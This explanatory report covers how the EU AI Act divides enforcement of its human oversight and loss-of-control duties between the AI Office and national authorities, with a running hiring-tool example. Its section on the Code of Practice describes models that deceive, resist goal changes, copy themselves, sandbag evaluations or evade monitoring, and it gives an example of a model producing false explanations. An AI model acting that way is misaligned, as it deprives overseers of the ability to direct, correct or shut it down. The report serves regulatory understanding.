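# Divided enforcement of AI control duties under the EU AI Act

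## What is the EU AI Act, and which authorities enforce it?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages until August 2028. Two groups of rules aim to keep AI under human control. Developers of the most capable AI models must manage the risk that people lose control of them. Organisations that build or use AI in sensitive areas, such as hiring or policing, must make sure that a competent person can understand, overrule and stop the system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on models through its AI Office. Authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of the rules on human oversight, although an amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, gave the AI Office a large share of that work.

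The Act also applies to companies based outside Europe. Its scope article, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, and firms abroad whose systems produce output used in the EU. The Act does not cover AI for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, or most research and testing before a model or system reaches the market.

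### Models, systems, providers and deployers

Suppose an employer buys a hiring tool from a software firm. The tool reads CVs, gives each candidate a score and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The software firm built the tool around a large language model, which it did not train but pays another company to access.

Under the Act, the language model is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a model with significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The hiring tool is an AI system, which the page defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, and the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*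 give a user interface as the example. In the hiring case, the software firm added a page for uploading CVs, instructions about what to look for in them, and the ranked list.

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that carry out actions as well as answer questions. The European Commission considers them subject to the rules for both models and systems, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface.

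A provider is whoever develops a model or a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The hiring example has two providers, the company that trained the model and the software firm that sells the tool. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that each has its own duties. The employer is a deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. A candidate who uses a chatbot at home to polish a CV is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

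A company can hold more than one of these roles. An employer that commissions a hiring tool and puts it into service under its own name is both the tool's provider and its deployer. If the model company also sold a hiring tool, it would be the provider of both the model and the system. This combination, called a same-provider system, has been supervised differently since July 2026.

### High-risk systems and models with systemic risk

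The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated the share of such systems at 85 per cent. The human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways.

Product safety law is one basis for classing an AI system as high-risk. The system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The AI Omnibus clarified that a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so a component that only adds convenience or efficiency does not have one.

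The other route is through a list of sensitive uses in *Annex III* (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. The employment area includes systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, so it clearly covers the hiring tool.

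The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who are free to review or override the ranking. The Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. If the Commission had decided otherwise, a software firm could have avoided the oversight duties by adding an override button, which is close to what those duties already require.

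Systems in a listed area are exempt if they do not materially influence the outcome. The Commission's examples include a tool that schedules interviews and one that checks whether a candidate is on the official register of a bar association. A tool that profiles people is never exempt, however small its part in the decision. The boundary is not quite settled. The Commission released draft guidelines on classification for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

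Whether a model carries systemic risk depends on how capable it is, not on a particular use such as hiring. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in total. A provider above the threshold can challenge this presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines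 on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

Providers of these models must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one, and they must assess and reduce the systemic risks. Those risks include loss of control, as well as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

In the hiring example, the two labels are independent. The tool is high-risk however powerful the underlying model is. The model's developer has to manage the risk of losing control of it only if it is a model with systemic risk, whether or not anyone uses it to sort CVs.

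### The authorities

The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. Under the Act, any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so the Office's decisions are the Commission's, not those of an independent agency.

Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, a national body that checks AI systems on its country's market. These authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They also take complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, such as a rejected job candidate. A state with several authorities must name one as its single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. Some states were late in setting up their authorities.

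The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for AI systems that EU institutions use. If the European Parliament's personnel department used the hiring tool, the department would answer to the Supervisor, not to a national authority.

Two other bodies advise but do not enforce the Act. The AI Board, made up of one representative from each member state, coordinates the national authorities and issues advice. The scientific panel's 60 independent experts support both the AI Office and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

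### Why there are two levels

Enforcement is split because of the way the Act came about. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems, sorted by risk, and was modelled on EU product-safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer shows that a product meets the requirements before selling it, and national inspectors check the market afterwards. The Act adopted much of the law's vocabulary, including "conformity assessment", "CE marking" and "recall". It also adopted the system of national inspectors, defining a market surveillance authority as the national authority that acts under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general regulation on product checks.

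The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, while negotiating the law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). European Sources Online dates the Council's position to December 2022, the Parliament's to June 2023, and their deal to 9 December 2023. Article 88, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission, rather than the national inspectors, exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter. It also requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office.

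The European Commission's *Recital 162* page gives the official reason for central enforcement, which is to make the best use of expertise and synergies at EU level. This argument is fairly strong for models, because one model can be used in products across all 27 countries, and without a central enforcer each country would need people able to test it. The argument is weaker for a hiring tool, because much depends on how a particular employer's recruiters use its rankings, and a national authority is closer to them.

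*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls the result a hybrid enforcement model. In simple terms, the AI Office in Brussels oversees models, and the member states oversee high-risk systems. In the hiring example, the model company answers to the AI Office, while the software firm and the employer answer to a national authority.

That version has been incomplete since the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gives the AI Office exclusive competence over most AI systems built on a model from the same provider, including those where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group, and over AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The lawmakers wanted the authority that supervises a model to also supervise the products its developer builds on it. If the model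 company began to sell its own hiring tool, the AI Office would therefore supervise it as the provider of that tool. An unrelated employer who bought the tool would still answer to a national authority.

### When the duties apply

The Omnibus also changed the timetable. These are the dates now in force that matter most for control:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including the management of systemic risk |
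| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas, including human oversight |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I |

Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its powers over model providers. The European Parliament and Council postponed these duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. The standards matter because the law presumes that a provider who follows them complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard,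 on quality management, and were still working on the others, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

Enforcement of the two sets of control duties therefore starts sixteen months apart. As of December 2026, the AI Office can act against a developer that neglects the risk of losing control of its model. National authorities can enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules, but no authority can yet penalise the software firm or the employer under the high-risk rules for poor human oversight of the hiring tool.

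Some tools will remain exempt from the high-risk duties after December 2027, because the duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before their starting date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A software firm that releases its hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting the duties, and private employers who use it are also exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

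## What do the control duties require of model developers, system providers and deployers?

The Act's control duties rest on two ideas of control. For the software firm that builds the hiring tool and the employer that uses it, control means that a person can catch and correct the tool's mistakes. For the model company, it means that people can still direct the model, change it and shut it down.

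### The software firm: a tool that people can oversee

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the purpose as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. In hiring, the most likely harm is an unfair score, for instance if the tool treats a four-year gap spent caring for a child as a weakness.

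The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a tool that sends rejection emails on its own needs stronger measures than one that only sorts a list.

Article 14 then names five things that the overseer must be able to do, each "as appropriate and proportionate":

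- **Understand and monitor the system.** The recruiter needs to know what the tool does well and badly, and must be able to notice faults and unexpected results. If it reads German CVs less reliably than English ones, the recruiter should know that.
- **Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act singles out systems that give people recommendations for their decisions, which is exactly what a ranking tool does.
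- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 72 might mean that the candidate meets 72 per cent of the job's requirements, or that they rank above 72 per cent of the other applicants. A recruiter who does not know which cannot judge the score.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output** in any particular situation. If the tool has already filtered someone out, the recruiter needs a way to find that application and bring it back.
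- **Intervene or stop the system**, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a hiring tool, a safe state might be one in which no more rejections go out and all applications remain available.

The wording on automation bias is fairly weak. The provider has to enable recruiters to stay aware of it, and an on-screen warning could arguably do that without changing how anyone works. But this awareness is one of the five abilities that serve the general requirement of effective oversight. A provider that knew recruiters were clicking past its warning would have trouble showing that its tool met that requirement.

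Article 14 also sets a minimum number of overseers, but only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition on camera footage. When such a system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 sets no minimum for hiring systems, so one recruiter may be enough.

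The recruiter depends on the instructions for use for much of what it needs to know. Article 13, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, requires the instructions to state how accurate the system was in testing and which known circumstances could reduce its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people. They must describe the oversight measures so that the customer knows what its staff have to do.

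Before selling the tool, the software firm must draw up technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. It must keep the documentation for ten years and prove compliance if an authority makes a reasoned request. If the firm later has reason to think that the tool does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool.

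### The employer: people who can do the overseeing

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. The employer must follow the tool's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The employer is otherwise free to organise its own staff and resources.

A person can have some of these four qualities and lack others. A recruiter may know the tool well but lack authority in practice, because a manager demands a written justification every time they depart from its ranking. Another may have full authority but too little support, because they have 400 applications to review in a morning. The Act sets no maximum workload or minimum hours of training, so an enforcement authority would have to judge such cases on their facts.

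The employer must also monitor the tool in use. If the employer has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. Serious incidents under the Act include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against candidates that resulted from using the tool could qualify even if nobody was physically harmed.

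Some of the employer's other duties help people check its oversight afterwards. It must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them, and tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it uses such a system on its own workforce, for example to rank staff for promotion, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. A public employer must assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe its oversight arrangements in that assessment. Most private employers do not have to do this for a hiring tool.

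The employer depends heavily on the software firm, because Article 26 refers back to the provider's instructions and to the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions do not mention that the tool penalises career breaks, a recruiter may follow them fully and still miss the problem.

### The model company: systemic risk

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

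- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using the model
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

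Article 55 does not mention loss of control. The Act comes closest to doing so in a recital. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks to which international work on AI has drawn attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital adds that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and that the model's autonomy and access to tools influence them.

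This gives a model company little idea of what to test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which independent experts drafted, provides the detail. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the chapter, this could happen if a model deceives people, resists changes to its goals, seeks power, copies or improves itself, or creates other AI systems on its own.

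### How the Code handles loss of control

Every company that follows the chapter must assess the risk of loss of control, even if it considers that risk remote.

The company first writes scenarios of how people might lose control of the model. It then gathers evidence from research, past incidents and tests of the model. The tests should cover what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, and some must be open-ended, to bring out behaviour nobody predicted. Testing for this risk is unusually difficult because the model may interfere with the test. The chapter's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The company uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

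Next, the company compares the results with acceptance criteria it has set for itself. For loss of control, these must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier the model has not yet reached. One tier might be the ability to carry out a forbidden task without being detected by a monitoring system (this example is not from the Code). The company must say what safeguards each tier would require and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier that any of the company's models has reached. It must also leave a safety margin, since tests can understate a model's abilities and safeguards can fail.

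If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. Possible safeguards include monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and removing training data that might teach the model to misreport its reasoning. The Code also mentions defences against a model that can undermine the other safeguards. The company's security plans must also cover insider threats, which the Code defines to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees.

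The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report must give the reasons the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must include the results of the relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company generally updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

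Some incidents have short reporting deadlines. If a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage, the company must send an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Code's main weakness is that it sets no common level of acceptable risk. Each company chooses its own tiers and safety margin, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Companies must justify their choices to the AI Office and, for much of the work, use methods that are at least state of the art. These requirements do constrain companies, but only to a limited extent while the science of testing for loss of control is immature.

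### Who has signed

The Code is voluntary. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

The list of signatories does not show how many companies follow the safety chapter. The chapter is relevant only to companies with the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says signing it is optional for companies that neither have nor plan to develop such a model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have presumably signed it, because the Commission notes that xAI signed only part of the Code and has no such note for them. Signatories discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code. Their meeting on 17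 July 2026 covered the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

A company that has not signed the Code must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies, at least until a European standard is available. It could hardly ignore loss of control, because the Commission, when it announced the start of enforcement, named this among the risks that these companies must address. For companies that have signed, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

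### Two meanings of control

The differences between the duties are easiest to see side by side.

| | Model developer (Article 55) | System provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A model, wherever people use it | A system, in its intended use and foreseeable misuse | The same system, in one organisation's work |
| Main source of danger | A model that acts against people's intentions | Errors in the tool, and a design that hides them | Staff who miss errors or cannot act on them |
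| Proof expected | A reasoned case, backed by tests, that the risk is acceptable | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | Suitable staff, monitoring and logs |
| When the duty is met | When the risk is acceptable, before release and afterwards | When overseers have the five abilities, from the first sale onwards | When competent people oversee the tool, for as long as the organisation uses it |

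Stopping an AI hiring tool, for example, is different from stopping the model behind it. When a recruiter presses the stop button, the tool halts, but the model keeps running for the model company's other customers. Shutting down the model is a much larger undertaking, and the recruiter cannot do it.

The sources of danger overlap somewhat. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page, on human oversight, describes built-in limits that the system cannot override, so Article 14 partly addresses systems that might not follow instructions, as well as inattentive staff. The Code, in turn, treats the level of human oversight as a factor that can raise or lower a model's systemic risk. It applies to models, not systems, but calls for the company to consider the software into which others may build the model.

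AI agents increase the overlap. An agent that reads applications, writes to candidates and books interviews can do more damage before a recruiter notices, so Article 14 requires stronger oversight measures. According to the European Commission's answers on agents, autonomy and tool use can also be decisive in whether the Commission designates the underlying model as one with systemic risk.

Both companies will find it difficult to prove compliance. The model company has to argue that something which may never have happened is sufficiently unlikely. The software firm has the easier question of whether recruiters can catch the tool's mistakes, but the Act does not say how to answer it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training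 and that there is a stop button, or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure how often they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

Checklists are cheap, but a firm can satisfy every item while its recruiters accept whatever the tool suggests. Experiments measure whether oversight works in practice, though they cost more, need specialists and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, such as by running an experiment where a checklist is inconclusive. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and national authorities may reach different conclusions.

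It seems feasible for the software firm behind a hiring tool to run a small experiment in which it plants 20 CVs with plainly wrong scores among 200 real ones and counts how many of those scores the recruiters correct. If they correct only two, the stop button and the training certificates are of little use.

### When one duty is met and another is not

Suppose the model company does everything Article 55 requires. It tests the model for deception and self-copying, finds the risk acceptable, secures the weights and sends the AI Office a thorough report. The software firm then builds a tool that shows recruiters only the top 20 of 300 applicants, each with an unexplained score. The recruiters do not know what the scores mean, and they cannot reverse rejections they never see. The tool fails Article 14 because of the software firm's design, so the model company's report would not reveal the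 failure.

Now suppose the software firm fixes this. Recruiters can see every applicant and the reasons for each score, and in a trial they catch most of the planted errors, so the tool passes. But the model company has released its model without checking whether the model can evade monitoring or copy itself to another server. This breaches Article 55, even though the model can only read CVs and return scores inside the hiring tool. The danger arises where other customers let the same model write code and operate servers, or inside the model company itself.

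The employer can breach Article 26 even if the model developer and the system provider comply with their own duties. It would do so, for example, by giving the improved tool to an intern who has had no training and is not allowed to depart from the ranking.

In some cases, though, a fault in the model prevents effective oversight of the tool. Suppose the model generates the reasons shown on the recruiter's screen, and it writes that a candidate "lacks project experience" when a foreign-sounding name actually lowered the score. Even a recruiter who reads the explanation carefully is misled. The software firm has given its customers a way to interpret the output, but the interpretation is false, and better screen design will not correct it.

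The Act tries to deal with such cases by requiring the model company to share information with the software firm. Article 53 requires model providers to give firms that build on their models enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. Article 25 also requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the software firm will receive. These rules are useful if the model company knows that its model gives false reasons, but a company that has never tested for this has no such information to pass on.

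## Which authority is responsible for which company and system?

A single AI product can have several supervisors, because the Act places separate duties on the company that develops the model, the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 88, only the Commission enforces the rules on models, and it does so through the AI Office. The company that trained the language model in the hiring example answers to the AI Office for its Article 55 duties, wherever it is based and whatever its customers build. A national authority cannot fine that company, even if it suspects the company of neglecting the risk of losing control of its model.

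National authorities are responsible for an AI system unless Article 75(1) assigns it to the AI Office. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, assigns the Office same-provider systems and systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office is "exclusively competent" for both, so national authorities can no longer act directly against the provider.

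This rule covers every duty the Act imposes for such a system, not just human oversight. Until the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, it mainly determines who enforces the bans and the transparency rules, for example against a model company's own chatbot.

### Systems built by the model's developer

Before the AI Omnibus, the 2024 version of Article 75(1) already gave the AI Office powers to monitor and supervise systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, but did not describe them as exclusive. According to a recital, supervision in such cases should take place at EU level to avoid overlapping competences. Since recitals do not create rules, a national authority could have argued that it kept its ordinary powers alongside the AI Office. The 2024 paragraph also had no exceptions and did not mention corporate groups, online platforms or deployers.

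The Omnibus settled the exclusivity question and extended the rule to groups. Under the old wording, a company that kept its model in one subsidiary and its products in another could have claimed that the two had different providers. The new wording covers providers within the same "undertaking". In EU competition law, where the term is common, an undertaking includes a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls, but normally not a minority investor without control. A software firm in which a model company holds a 10 per cent stake would therefore probably stay with its national authority.

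The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, justifies the change in its recitals by the need for coherence, clarity and effectiveness and by the reach of these systems. This argument is reasonable for a hiring tool whose faults come from the model, because the AI Office can already demand information about the model from its developer and would not have to ask another authority to look at the product. The argument is weaker if the fault is a badly designed screen, which an inspector can examine without knowing much about the model.

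The same-provider rule applies to every general-purpose model, including those without systemic risk. A ten-person start-up that trained a modest general-purpose model and built a hiring tool on it would answer to the AI Office for both. If the start-up had instead trained a model that could only score CVs, its national authority would supervise the tool, even though the same company had made both.

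The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025) slides for member state delegates show this boundary in a diagram. National authorities remain responsible for systems built on narrow models or on another company's general-purpose model. The boundary also applies to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing new systems. National sandboxes cannot admit systems that fall under the AI Office, but the Office may set up its own sandbox.

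A provider can therefore change its supervisor by changing its model. If the software firm replaced its licensed language model with a general-purpose model of its own, supervision of the tool would pass from the national authority to the AI Office. If a model company switched its hiring tool to a competitor's model, supervision would pass from the AI Office to the national authority. Recruiters might not notice either change. Some products send easy requests to one model and hard ones to another, and Article 75(1) does not specify which authority is responsible if only one of the models is the provider's own.

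Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale. Among the Annex III systems, this currently applies only to biometric ones. If a model company sells such a system, the AI Office also takes over responsibility for the assessment. It must entrust the assessment to a notified body, an organisation that checks products against EU requirements and, in this case, acts on the Commission's behalf.

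### The exceptions

Four groups of same-provider systems stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys
- systems in the critical infrastructure area of Annex III, meaning safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions, insofar as Article 74(6) covers those systems
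- systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps a judge to research the law and apply it to the facts.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 already contained the exception for products, and the other three emerged from the negotiations on the Omnibus. The official reason for the exceptions is that some areas have their own sectoral supervision. This reason is most convincing for products. An authority that already inspects medical devices knows how doctors use them and what happens when they fail, so it makes sense for it to inspect the AI in a scanner along with the other parts.

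The exception for police forces, border authorities and banks is narrow, because it depends on who provides the system, not on what the system is for. A police force benefits only if it provides a system built on a general-purpose model that it also developed. Hardly any police force does this, and one that builds on somebody else's model stays under national supervision anyway. If a model company sells the police a tool for assessing evidence, however, the company is the provider, so the AI Office would supervise the tool's design even though policing has specialised national supervisors.

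The reference to Article 74(6) adds a drafting problem. That paragraph, which the Omnibus left unchanged, assigns financial institutions' high-risk systems to the national authorities that supervise those institutions, as long as the systems are directly connected with the institutions' financial services. It does not mention police or border authorities, so if the condition is read literally, none of their systems would fall under the exception. The lawmakers presumably meant the condition to limit only the exception for financial institutions. A bank's credit-scoring tool would then fall under the exception, but a hiring tool for its own staff might not.

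The scope of the exception for products is also uncertain, because it covers systems "related to" them. Phones and smart speakers are radio equipment, and Annex I includes the EU's radio equipment law. On a broad reading, national authorities would therefore still supervise a phone maker's assistant even if it ran on the company's own model. The stated reason for the exceptions supports a narrower reading, since authorities that check radio equipment do not specialise in supervising conversation software.

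The infrastructure exception probably matters most for keeping AI under control. Suppose a model company sells a system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. The AI Office examines whether the model might deceive people or resist shutdown, while a national authority examines whether the grid's engineers can override the system. Neither is responsible for both, and a failure could cut off power to hospitals and homes. But stopping a grid controller safely is an electrical engineering problem, and a national authority with access to the energy regulator's staff can judge it better than the AI Office's model specialists.

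The European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for systems that the EU's own bodies put into service or use, even if the system and its model come from the same company.

### Very large platforms and search engines

Under Article 75(1) of the AI Act, the AI Office also supervises the providers of AI systems that are, or form part of, a platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The Commission designates platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and these services then have the DSA's strictest duties.

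This rule applies regardless of who developed the model. For example, if LinkedIn, a designated platform, built a candidate-ranking function into its platform, it would answer to the AI Office as the function's provider, whether the function ran on LinkedIn's own model, a competitor's or a narrow one. The four exceptions would not apply either, because under the text they are exceptions only to the same-provider rule.

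This arrangement exists because the Commission already supervises these services under the DSA, and lawmakers wanted it to use its powers under both laws coherently. According to the amending regulation's recitals, the examination of an AI system in such a service starts with the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits. The Commission staff who enforce the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

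Although both teams are in the Commission, the recitals allow officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the DSA team learned from an audit that users could not switch off an AI function, it might therefore be unable to pass that finding to the AI Act team as evidence.

A system's supervisor can also change as soon as a designation takes effect. The Commission designated Reddit on 31 August 2026. If Reddit had an AI function built on another company's model, the function's provider would have answered to a national authority before the designation took effect and to the AI Office afterwards.

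### Design and use under different authorities

Under Article 75(1), the AI Office is responsible for a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. For example, a model company that recruits engineers with its own hiring tool answers to the AI Office for the model, the tool and its recruiters' use of the tool. If an unrelated supermarket chain buys the tool, a national authority is responsible for overseeing how the chain's recruiters use it.

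This splits enforcement of the human oversight rules for the supermarket's hiring between the EU and national levels. Under Article 14, the AI Office judges whether the tool lets recruiters understand and reverse its scores. Under Article 26, the national authority judges whether the supermarket has chosen competent recruiters and given them enough training, authority and support.

Suppose a Spanish authority finds that the supermarket's recruiters have not corrected any scores in six months, and the supermarket replies that the screen hides rejected applicants. If an unrelated software firm had built the tool on a licensed model, the authority could examine the supermarket and the tool, and order corrections to either. If the model's provider also built the tool, the authority has no power over the design. It can ask the AI Office to act, and it can presumably also order the supermarket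 to suspend the tool until recruiters can oversee it, but the suspension would leave other customers with the same screen.

The AI Office, by contrast, can assess the tool's design but not how the supermarket uses it. It may conclude that the design is adequate because a trained recruiter can find the rejected applicants in two clicks, but it has no legal authority to examine whether the supermarket's recruiters have the training and time to do so. To learn how people use the tool, it needs information from the provider or from national authorities in up to 27 countries.

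The two judgments also depend on each other. The national authority judges whether the supermarket follows the provider's instructions for use, as Article 26 requires, but only the AI Office can make the provider correct inadequate instructions. If the instructions recommend checking one rejection in a hundred, a supermarket that does so has a fairly good defence, although the national authority could still argue that the recruiters lack the necessary support.

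Reports of serious incidents follow the same division. The supermarket informs the provider first and then the national authority. The provider reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located. If the model company has its EU base in Ireland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, even if the incident happened in Spain. The Spanish authority would have to rely on the supermarket's report unless Ireland or the AI Office shared more than the rule requires.

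The deployer rule can also divide supervision of a platform between national and EU authorities. Suppose a very large platform integrates an outside firm's AI system into its service. The AI Office supervises the outside firm. But the platform is only a deployer and belongs to a different undertaking, so a national authority supervises its use of the system under the AI Act, while the Commission continues to supervise the platform under the DSA.

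### Who enforces in eight typical cases

The table applies these rules to specific systems. The deployer is an organisation in the EU that is independent of the model's developer, except where a company uses its own tool.

| Case | Model | System | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool built on another firm's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| Hiring tool sold by the model's developer | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
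| Hiring tool that the model's developer uses for its own recruitment | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
| Credit-scoring tool sold by the model's developer to a bank | AI Office | AI Office | National financial supervisor |
| Credit-scoring tool that a bank builds itself on a licensed model | AI Office | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
| Grid controller sold by the model's developer | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
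| Medical device sold by the model's developer | AI Office | National authority for medical devices | National authority |
| ChatGPT, used by a company for office work | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |

The bank deals with different authorities depending on whether it buys or builds the tool. If it buys the model company's tool, its financial supervisor can examine how loan officers use the scores but cannot order changes to the software. The exception for financial institutions does not apply, because the bank uses the tool but does not provide it. If the bank builds the tool, the financial supervisor is responsible for both its design and its use. This would also be true if the bank's own group had trained the general-purpose model, because the exception would then apply. In every case, the AI Office remains responsible for the model.

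Under certain conditions, a member state may name a different authority for financial institutions, so the bank's supervisor will not always be the one in the table.

### ChatGPT after its designation

OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most prominent service to which both routes to the AI Office apply. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its press release *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional DSA duties, which include assessing risks to minors, fundamental rights and elections.

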